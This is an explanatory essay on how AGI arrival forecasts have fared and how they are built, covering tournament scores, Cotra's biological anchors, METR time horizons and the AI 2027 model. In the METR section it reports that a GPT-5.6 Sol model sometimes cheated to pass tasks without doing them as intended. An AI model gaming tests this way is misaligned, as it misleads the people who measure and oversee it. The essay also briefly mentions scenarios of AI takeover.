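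Nobody can score those forecasts until the question closes. So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
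| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four results, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' figures imply that the chance of all four happening was about 3 in 100,000 if the results were independent, and at most 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one, if they were as closely linked as possible. The results were linked to some degree, because better language models helped with all of them. For the experts, the range is 0.2% to 8.6%. This is decent evidence that the superforecasters were overconfident about AI, and weaker evidence that the experts were.

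Across the whole tournament, however, the experts were about as accurate as the other group. Individuals in both groups also did no better than two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. They also greatly underestimated the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

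The mistakes about AI tests probably justify some doubt about the 1% forecast for AGI, since someone surprised by AI's progress in mathematics may also be underestimating its progress elsewhere. But in the tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no relation to beliefs about long-term risks, so a good short-term record was little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust.

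The superforecasters' 1% is also a risky forecast. If Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030, the logarithmic score will be −4.61 for a forecast of 1%, −3.51 for 3% and −2.41 for 9%. If he doesn't, the scores will be −0.01, −0.03 and −0.09, so the superforecasters would gain very little from forecasting 1% instead of 3% or 9%.

### Forecasting test scores

The superforecasters' mistake about MATH repeated one from the year before. In mid-2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI score on MATH in June 2022. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected 12.7%, and many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva model reached about 50%.

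Forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023, but Steinhardt's own forecasts did well. AI's MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and its MMLU score at the 66th, both near the middle of the range he expected. Two results are too few to establish a track record, but they suggest that forecasters don't inevitably underestimate AI.

The LEAP panel of AI experts also underestimated how fast AI would improve on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

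The score is less impressive than it sounds because the problem set was small. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time. The forecast was also about the best score by any model, and testing several models makes it more likely that one scores high by chance.

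The same reader pointed out that four earlier models had each solved only one problem, but had solved three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to the total that AI systems had solved. The problems change over time, so later models might score lower on a new set. That won't affect the forecast, because the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

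Forecasters don't always underestimate how well AI will do on tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for five benchmarks with the results.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
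| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The forecasters correctly expected rapid progress. On FrontierMath, for example, the best score was 2% when they made their forecasts, or 24% if they made them after OpenAI announced its o3 model.

### Dartmouth, Dreyfus and the radiologists

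People who warn against optimism about AI often start with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave the field its name. The organizers, including John McCarthy and the mathematician Claude Shannon, proposed in 1955 that ten people spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" over the summer.

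The Dartmouth proposal was more modest than its reputation suggests. One advance on one problem would have met its goal, and it didn't promise human-level AI by September. Still, Armstrong and colleagues judge that it badly underestimated the difficulty, and that the tasks remained unfinished in 2014. Language models have since learned to use language well, more than sixty years after the workshop.

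The proposal also conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This conjecture had no deadline, so the slow progress of the following decades didn't refute it.

The organizers had good reasons to be confident. Some had built computers or programming languages, and they had a record of turning complex problems into simple models. Armstrong and colleagues think the organizers' proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, would have looked much less reliable by the same standards. But his 1965 paper attacking the field, *Alchemy and AI*, correctly predicted that the optimism would fade and that good chess computers were still a long way off.

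But Dreyfus also claimed, in Armstrong and colleagues' paraphrase, that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of human language. This was true of the computers of 1965 and stayed largely true for decades, but it was wrong as a claim about what computers could ever do. He forecast the pace of progress much better than its limits, while the opposite was true of the Dartmouth organizers.

A more recent prediction, which people often mock, dates from 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now", and called it "just completely obvious" that AI would surpass them. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

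The Mayo Clinic's hiring is good evidence against Hinton's advice, but much weaker evidence about AI's ability to read scans. A hospital might hire more radiologists because it does more scans, or because radiologists do other work that AI can't. It's also only one hospital. Hinton's mistake was to infer how many people employers would need only from what a machine would be able to do.

### The forecasts that people remember

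Hinton's prediction is famous because it was bold, came from a leading researcher and turned out to be wrong. If he had predicted only that radiologists would gradually use more software, people probably wouldn't still quote it.

Remembering bold failures more than other forecasts can badly distort the record. Suppose people make 20 bold forecasts and 80 cautious ones, and 10 of the bold ones and 20 of the cautious ones fail. The overall failure rate is 30%. If everyone remembers the 10 bold failures but only a tenth of the other 90 forecasts, they will remember 19 forecasts, of which 12 failed, so the failure rate will seem to be 63%.

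People who publish forecasts may also be unusual. Armstrong and colleagues mention some evidence, from a single case, that experts who volunteer a date for AI hold different views from the rest of their field.

AGI forecasts have a more basic problem. As long as AGI hasn't arrived, every forecast whose date has passed must have been too early. A list of failed dates would therefore contain only optimists, even if most forecasters were far too pessimistic. Claims that AI will never do something have the opposite problem, because they can be proved wrong at any time but never confirmed, so every settled example is one that was wrong.

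Surveys and tournaments are much better evidence, because the organizers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers.

### Tests and the wider world

A common view is that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate what it will do in the world. The claim about tests has decent support. Since 2021, forecasters have underestimated scores in both of Steinhardt's contests, on all four of the tournament's AI questions and on LiveCodeBench Pro. Epoch AI's results for 2025 are the main exception.

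The 2016 survey only partly fits this pattern. Two of the late milestones, laundry and phone banking, fit because they are practical jobs. But three others were video games, which have clear rules and scores, like a benchmark. Perhaps developers were working on other things, since companies spent enormous sums on language models after 2016 and probably very little on AI that plays Angry Birds.

The date of a forecast may also matter more than its subject. The Dartmouth organizers overestimated what machines could do, whereas later forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics after 2021. Someone who studied only the first few decades of AI could easily conclude that people always overestimate its abilities.

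The second half of the reading, about effects in the world, rests mostly on individual stories, such as Hinton's. Prospect adds that self-driving cars have taken far longer than people expected because driving involves many unusual situations. Armstrong and Sotala cite a 2011 forecast that AI would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade, which it had not done by 2021. All of these could be examples of selective memory, since bold forecasts that fail become famous.

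ChatGPT, however, reached 100 million users within two months, faster than almost any earlier software product. Sarma and colleagues point out that signing up is much easier than reorganizing a business, and a study of the Danish labour market found that AI had very little effect through early 2024.

An experiment by the research organization METR shows one way people could come to expect too much. Experienced programmers worked on some tasks with AI tools from early 2025 and on others without them. They took 19% longer with the tools, but believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. If people can't tell whether AI is saving them time, they will probably struggle to forecast how soon it will transform an industry. (The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% says little about the current ones.)

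Raising the median forecasts by ten points to correct for this pattern would have reduced their average error only from 10.1 points to 9.8 on the four benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison that use percentages. The forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld would have improved, but those for the other two would have worsened by almost as much.

There is no similar set of scored forecasts for AI's effects on the economy. The 2022 tournament included questions on labour-force participation and on software and information services' share of American output, but those can't be scored until 2030.

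## How detailed models make AGI forecasts look firmer than they are

Nobody can score AGI forecasts yet, so some forecasters have tried to support their dates with quantitative models. They choose figures for inputs such as the cost of chips, and the model calculates a year from them. Three of these models have been especially influential since 2020, and each one's forecast depends heavily on an assumption that is hard to see in the result.

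### Cotra's biological anchors

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive. The term means AI with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution, which isn't quite the same as AGI. As Epoch AI explains, she divided the problem into two questions: how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford that much.

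Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, answered the first question with six comparisons to biology, called "anchors". The simplest is the computation a brain does over a human lifetime. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does 10²⁴ in its first 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years). Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", mainly because AI systems need far more data than people do.

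Three other anchors assume that developers train a neural network somewhat larger than a brain. The compute needed is

F × H × D

- F is the number of operations per second of experience, about 10¹⁶.
- H is the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience the system needs before it can tell whether it did well.
- D is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of parameters.

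With a horizon of 32 seconds, Cotra's median is 10³¹ operations, which corresponds to about 3 × 10¹³ examples. If the system has to learn from projects that last a year, the median rises to 10³⁸.

| Anchor | Basis | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's calculation up to age 32, times 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
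| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the calculation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | – | 10% |

(The lifetime median is 10²⁸ rather than 10²⁷ because Cotra reduced the probability of amounts that companies could already afford. If those were enough, she reasoned, some company would probably have built the system.)

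The medians span thirteen powers of ten. Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was the horizon. In one of her examples, a fixed fraction of the training goes to the skills with the quickest feedback, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next quickest, and so on. If the fraction is four fifths, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If it is one fifth, the average is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, and nobody knew which fraction was closer to the truth.

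Cotra then combined the anchors with forecasts of computer prices, spending and algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the 169-page report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### The input that moved the date

The anchors are the most memorable part of the report, but they didn't cause the most trouble. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander points out that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the forecast, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out.

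The rate of progress in algorithms matters much more. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, which is about a 1.3-fold gain a year. Epoch AI later put the gain at 3-fold a year. Developers also increased their real compute faster than she expected, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

To get from 10²³ operations, roughly what the largest training runs used in 2020, to the medium-horizon median takes 11.5 powers of ten. At constant growth, the time needed is

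- 11.5 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 21 years
- 11.5 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 11 years

(Cotra's median was later than 2041 because she expected spending growth to slow.) By comparison, a tenfold error in the anchor would move the first of these dates by less than two years.

Cotra had openly acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition in which the required compute halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought progress would be harder on a transformative task than on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that the rate varies tenfold between tasks and is faster at the frontier.

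Alexander reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety at Apollo Research, called the model overconfident because it used single values for core variables such as algorithmic efficiency. I think this is right. The report looked very cautious because it gave a very wide range for the compute required, but it gave hardly any range for a number that compounds every year.

When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a 2023 version of Cotra's model, the median moved to 2030. Alexander is impressed that correcting one or two inputs produces a date that "matches the current vibes", but current opinion hasn't been tested either. AGI had not arrived when he wrote, so the earlier forecast of 2052 could still turn out to be closer than 2030, even though it used faulty inputs.

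### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that the whole method is wrong, whatever numbers go into it. He expects AGI to use computation so differently from brains or evolution that the amounts they used tell us very little about when it will arrive. A brain also runs on 20 watts, but nobody would use that to estimate the power consumption of the first AGI. Combining several irrelevant estimates and putting wide ranges around them doesn't make them relevant.

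He also argues that the date depends on how much people know about building AI, how fast that knowledge grows, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Only the supply of compute is easy to plot. This resembles McCarthy's old reply to Moravec, that the field lacked ideas rather than computers.

Yudkowsky's best argument starts from the estimate that better algorithms only halve the compute needed every two to three years. At that rate, 15 years of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 50, so researchers should have been able to match any AI system of 2021 with the techniques of 2006 and 50 times the compute. That seems absurd, because in 2006 nobody knew how to make very deep networks work. Yudkowsky had found the weak input, but he took it as a sign that the approach was hopeless rather than that the number needed correcting.

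His own guess about the technology was less accurate. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". Much better models followed, though developers also changed their training methods, so these models didn't cleanly test the exact design he had in mind. Still, anyone who used his guess to predict the next five years would have badly underestimated progress.

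Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report is better at bounding the date of transformative AI than at pinpointing it. He argued that by the time developers can afford to build transformative AI by a crude and expensive route, somebody will probably have built it, through that route or a cheaper one. On his blog, Cold Takes, he concedes that the model "acts as if" AI will arrive in one particular way, and that AI almost certainly won't arrive that way.

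A bound of this kind can hold even if the inputs are badly wrong. Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets* describes a conservative version of the model in which chips improve more slowly and become at most 10,000 times as efficient as they were. That version still gives a 50% chance by 2100. But the bound holds only if the expensive route would succeed, which Yudkowsky doubted.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years away. Yudkowsky found it suspicious that a 2020 report with so many adjustable inputs had ended up near 2050. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people who had used the report had medians of 15 years or less. This is a good answer to the charge that the model automatically gives 30 years, but it also suggests that the model doesn't constrain forecasts much, since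 people using the same 169-page report reached medians at least 25 years apart.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She now gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had come to think that short-horizon training might be enough, and AI had improved surprisingly fast. She had also loosened her definition of transformative AI, which accounts for part of the change.

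### Extrapolating METR's time horizons

Many forecasters now start from measurements of AI systems instead of brains. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI system. It then fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time people needed. The system's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. (It has nothing to do with Cotra's effective horizon, which concerned feedback during training.)

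In 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 more doublings.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Since 2019 it has been about seven months, and the slower column in this table uses 207 days.

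| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 89 days each | At 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 143 days | 332 days |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 301 days | 700 days |
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 382 days | 889 days |

The central estimate gives 300 to 700 days, and uncertainty in the starting value widens this to between about 140 and 890 days. METR tested the model in March 2026, so the forecast dates run from August 2026 to August 2028. The earliest date had passed by October 2026, and METR's tasks couldn't show whether any system had met it.

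METR warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a system completes nearly all the tasks, its few failures on the longest ones largely determine where the curve crosses 50%, so adding or removing a handful of tasks could move the horizon a lot.

The scoring rules can matter even more. METR gave three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated by getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours under a treatment in between. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, or more than 400 days of progress at the fast rate. Sol had already passed a working month if cheating counted as success, but if it counted as failure, Sol was still 346 days away at the fast rate and 804 at the slow one.

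A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. METR's curve has roughly the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Success is 80% at t = h/4^(1/b). In METR's original study the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to b ≈ 0.86. If that ratio still held, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of only 3.2 hours. It would need 5.7 doublings to reach a working month at 80%, which takes about 510 days at the fast rate and 1,180 at the slow one.

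Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses the stricter standard of 80% reliability and estimates that, with a doubling time of 170 days, AI was about four years away from completing month-long tasks. That is 8.6 doublings, which implies a starting point of about 26 minutes. The post does not express much confidence in extending the trend that far. Growth in compute would probably start to slow near the end of the period, delaying the date, but horizons might also begin to grow faster than exponentially, bringing it forward. A range based on the starting value and the doubling time accounts for neither possibility.

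Even a correct prediction of when AI will reach the horizon wouldn't tell us when AGI will arrive. METR's tasks have to be self-contained enough to score, but a month of ordinary work usually isn't, because it depends on colleagues who change their minds and instructions that nobody wrote down.

### The model behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. Its timeline is based on a model, published by the same team, that forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will exist. This is an AI that can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineers, but much faster and more cheaply.

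One variant of the model extends METR's time horizons. The modellers chose ranges for the current horizon, the horizon a superhuman coder would need and the first doubling time. They assumed that AI would speed up research as it improved, and ran the simulation many times with values drawn from these ranges. The other variant starts from scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds time for the differences between the benchmark and real work. The two variants gave median dates of 2027 and 2028.

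In many runs of the first variant, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

However large n is, this never exceeds 10T. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

The critic titotal objected to this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) because it fitted METR's past measurements poorly and the modellers had given little justification for its shape. The forecast also depended little on the data, since even a large error in its main measurement, the starting time horizon, would hardly change it. Going from 15 minutes to a working month takes 9.4 doublings, or 28 months under the formula. If AI systems had started out a thousand times worse, with a horizon of 0.9 seconds, they would get there in 39 months, only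 11 months later. If every doubling took the same time, the same change would add 45 months.

Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, defended faster-than-exponential growth by arguing that a system that can do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon by METR's definition, so if AGI is possible, the trend has to bend upwards at some point. That's a reasonable argument for a bend, but it doesn't establish when the bend starts or how sharp it is, and the forecast date depends on both.

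The shape matters more as the distance grows. The table starts from 16 hours, assumes that the first doubling takes 120 days, and leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research.

| Target | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 360 days | 406 days | 457 days |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 624 days | 836 days | 1,131 days |
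| A career (80,000 hours) | 871 days | 1,475 days | 2,672 days |

The three curves reach a one-month horizon about 100 days apart, so noisy measurements could easily make them indistinguishable there, but they reach a career-long horizon almost five years apart. Forecasters' estimates of the horizon AI needs before it can automate research range at least from a month to a career, so the choice of curve and target can give almost any date from 2027 to the mid-2030s.

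Lifland and his colleagues accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model. In July 2025, partly because of those corrections, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. The team, now called the AI Futures Project, later built a new model. Its original version used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute AI needs to automate coding. In a 2026 update, the team moved its dates slightly earlier and felt "somewhat more confident" because it had improved the model and its evidence.

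They have also graded the scenario, and estimate that reality is moving at 65% to 90% of its pace. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. That would take 26 months at 90% of the pace and 35 months at 65%, which moves the arrival to about May or June 2027 or about March 2028, respectively.

This is much better than most scenarios do, but a percentage of the pace can only be converted into a date if events are following the scenario's path. The early part of the scenario mostly continues existing trends. The later part depends on AI greatly speeding up its own development, and we can't infer from benchmark progress at 65% of the expected pace whether that speedup will happen at 65% of the expected pace, at the full pace or not at all.

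### What a simulation leaves out

A simulation picks a value for each input, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the dates shows how much the uncertainty in the inputs matters. But the formula that turns inputs into dates is usually the same in every run. If it's wrong, every run will be wrong, and adding more runs will make the chart smoother without correcting the error.

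Modellers can reduce the problem by treating the formula as another uncertain input, as the AI 2027 team did when they gave some probability to each of several curves. But this only covers the possibilities that somebody thought of. Cotra set aside 10% for "none of these" to allow for the unexpected, but it covered only worlds in which AI needs more compute than evolution used, and she assumed that transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century in those worlds. She had no similar entry for a new way of building AI with far less compute.

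She knew about this. As Karnofsky's reply quotes her, the model estimates when enough compute for one approach will be affordable, not when transformative AI will arrive. She expected it to give too high a probability in the short term, when data or regulation might cause delays, and too low a probability in the long term, when people might have found another approach. Her final step was to judge that these omitted factors roughly cancelled out, so she treated the result as a rough central estimate. She admitted that she was "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations".

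Lifland made a similar adjustment, of two or three years. The two variants of his model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he gave some weight to the possibility that the model rested on confused ideas, used a poor framework or left out important factors. A chart of the simulated dates would not show this allowance for the model being wrong.

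Readers rarely make this adjustment for themselves. Yudkowsky complained that a huge, careful report full of alternative calculations gains authority from its caveats, even when the right conclusion would be to throw it out and start again. That's too harsh on Cotra's report, which correctly treated growing compute as central to progress in AI. But he has a point about the effect on readers, because a modeller who lists twenty uncertainties seems to have listed them all.

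### Why explicit models are still useful

When an explicit model fails, people can find out which part failed. Crox could locate the biggest error in Cotra's forecast because Cotra had written down a number for algorithmic progress, along with her source and her doubts about it. The blogger nostalgebraist had already singled out that number as a reason for caution, and Hobbhahn had guessed that it was too low. Similarly, titotal could test the AI 2027 curve against METR's data because the equation was public.

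Critics can't inspect or correct the inputs to a forecast that comes from intuition alone. Between 2022 and 2023, the AI Impacts survey's median forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and people are still guessing at the reasons. An expert's intuitive forecast may still be more accurate than that of any of these models.

Models also make disagreements more productive. Two people, one who forecasts AGI in 2030 and one who forecasts it in 2050, can put their own figures into the same spreadsheet. They may find that they differ only about algorithms, and can then look for evidence on that. If they agree on every input but still disagree about the date, they disagree about the model's structure.

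A model can still be inaccurate when it comes out, and correcting it takes time and depends on somebody being willing to read the code. Nobody measured how far off Cotra's growth rates were for about five years, and funders were using her report in the meantime. Sarma and colleagues want institutions to test influential AI models as thoroughly as they test climate and economic models, by challenging the core assumptions, publishing how the results change with the inputs, and comparing predictions with outcomes. They also want these institutions to be independent of the companies whose future they are predicting. A pseudonymous blogger did much of this work for the AI 2027 model, more than two months after the scenario came out.

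## How to state an AGI forecast with its uncertainty

A single date for AGI, whether it comes from a detailed model or from intuition, leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. A better forecast includes a definition of AGI, several percentiles for the arrival date, and a probability that AGI never arrives or doesn't arrive this century. It also includes the forecaster's assumptions and the evidence that would change the forecast.

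| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | AI can do 95 of 100 remote jobs, drawn at random from an official list, as well as the average person in the job. A panel named in advance decides. |
| Percentiles | 10% by 2029, 25% by 2032, 50% by 2039, 75% by 2060 |
| Not this century, or never | 12% |
| Condition | No law or treaty stops companies from training larger models |
| Evidence for earlier dates | AI completes most multiweek software projects without help before 2028 |
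| Evidence for later dates | It still can't do so by 2030 |

### Saying what would count

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make this forecast testable. Redwood infers that such AI could do nearly all AI research, nearly all the remote research work of a typical company in most scientific fields, and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by July 1, 2027, Redwood will count the prediction as wrong.

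Anthropic's words "we expect" don't give a probability, so its prediction can't be scored without assuming one. Redwood assumes about 50%, and puts its own probability at 6%. If the AI Anthropic predicted doesn't exist by the deadline, the logarithmic scores will be −0.69 for Anthropic and −0.06 for Redwood. If it does exist, they will be −0.69 and −2.81.

Redwood also works out what Anthropic should expect to see on the way to powerful AI by March 2027. On its proposed path, AI would speed up an AI company's research engineers almost threefold by June 2026. Sources differ on whether that happened. The AI Futures Project collected estimates of the speed-up in coding for its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Anthropic's staff put it at about fourfold in April, on average, while Kokotajlo estimated twofold in August. A study by METR found a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers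 too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A forecast of such a quantity should therefore specify how it will be measured as well as its value.

Some important events are hard to define this precisely. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can't say exactly when they enter it, but they can plan for it from below, and later they all agree that they are above it. Ord forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The two could happen years apart, and testing for the first would be dangerous. But his definition is close to what he wants to know, which is how long people have to prepare.

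A forecaster with the same aim can state two probabilities. They might give the remote-jobs event a 50% chance by 2035, and add that if it happens, transformative AI has a 60% chance of following within three years. Together these imply at least a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2038. Other people can check whether the remote-jobs event happened by 2035.

### The peak, the median and the headline

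Kokotajlo publishes a probability distribution for when AI will match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. When Ord described it in March 2026, it peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves 10% on each side, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

The peak of a forecast distribution is the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. If the distribution has a long tail of late dates, the peak tends to come early, so AGI probably won't have arrived by the time it passes. The median avoids that problem but doesn't show the spread. Ord thinks almost everyone would hear "4 years" as something like "between 3 and 5 years", but Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance to the next year and another 10% to dates more than 25 years away.

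A headline year can stop corresponding to any particular probability. When the team began writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team tried to describe what it thought was most likely, and that people could debate whether this meant the median or the mode (the peak of the distribution).

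Newspapers then treated 2027 as a confident prediction, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Some later compared it with Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030 and reported a delay. Measured from mid-2027, the delay appears to be about three and a half years, but his median had moved by about two and a half.

Several of the same newspapers also used the date that a model gives when every input is set to its median. This can differ a lot from the median date. Suppose three obstacles must be overcome one after another before AGI, and each takes one year with 60% probability and six years with 40%. The median for each obstacle is one year, so the model with median inputs gives three years. But all three obstacles take one year in only 0.6³, or 22%, of cases, and the median total is eight years.

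### Why disagreement should widen the range

Ord argues that people should have broad timelines, rather than short or long ones, because well-informed experts still disagree so much. In February 2025, Amodei said that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who gives a narrow range has to believe that experts with forecasts outside it have almost no chance of being more accurate.

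Ord adds that many of these experts give wide ranges themselves. In the leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He gave essentially the same figures in Wiblin's July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

One way to turn disagreement into a forecast is to average the experts' probabilities. Suppose three forecasters give AGI by 2030 a 50%, 20% and 5% chance. Someone with no reason to trust one more than another gets

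(0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.25

and can do the same for later dates.

| AGI by | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 2040 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 2060 | 90% | 75% | 50% | 72% |
| 2100 | 95% | 90% | 75% | 87% |

Forecaster A is 90% sure of AGI by 2060, but the average doesn't reach 90% this century. To stay at 45% for 2030, a person would have to give A about 87% of the weight and split the rest between B and C. That much weight might be reasonable if they have found a specific mistake in the other two forecasts, but not if they merely find A more convincing.

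Averaging also limits the damage from trusting the wrong person. The average of three forecasts always gives the actual outcome at least a third of the probability that the best forecaster gave it, so its logarithmic score is at most ln 3, or about 1.10, worse than the best forecaster's. It's better to average probabilities than dates, because there is no date halfway between 2030 and never.

The method needs forecasts of the same event, since otherwise some of the spread comes only from differences in wording. Ord's example meets this requirement, because Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast in 2023 when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Ord thinks people could do a lot worse than mix their three answers. The result also depends on who is included. Adding two more people who agree with A would raise the average for 2030 from 25% to 35%, even if they had only copied A. 80,000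 Hours puts some weight on each of five groups of forecasters and finds weaknesses in all of them, so the choice of weights is a judgment that a forecaster should state.

### What a narrow range has to earn

Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2030, and another gives 40%.

| | AGI arrives in the window | AGI doesn't arrive in the window |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score for 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 |
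| Logarithmic score for 40% | −0.92 | −0.51 |

The 90% forecast gains 0.81 if AGI arrives in those years and loses 1.79 if it doesn't. If q is the true chance, the 90% forecast has the better average score only when

0.81 × q > 1.79 × (1 − q)

which requires q to be above about 69%. With the Brier score, the threshold is 65%. Someone whose evidence supports 60% should therefore not round up to 90%. On average, they would do worse than the person who said 40%.

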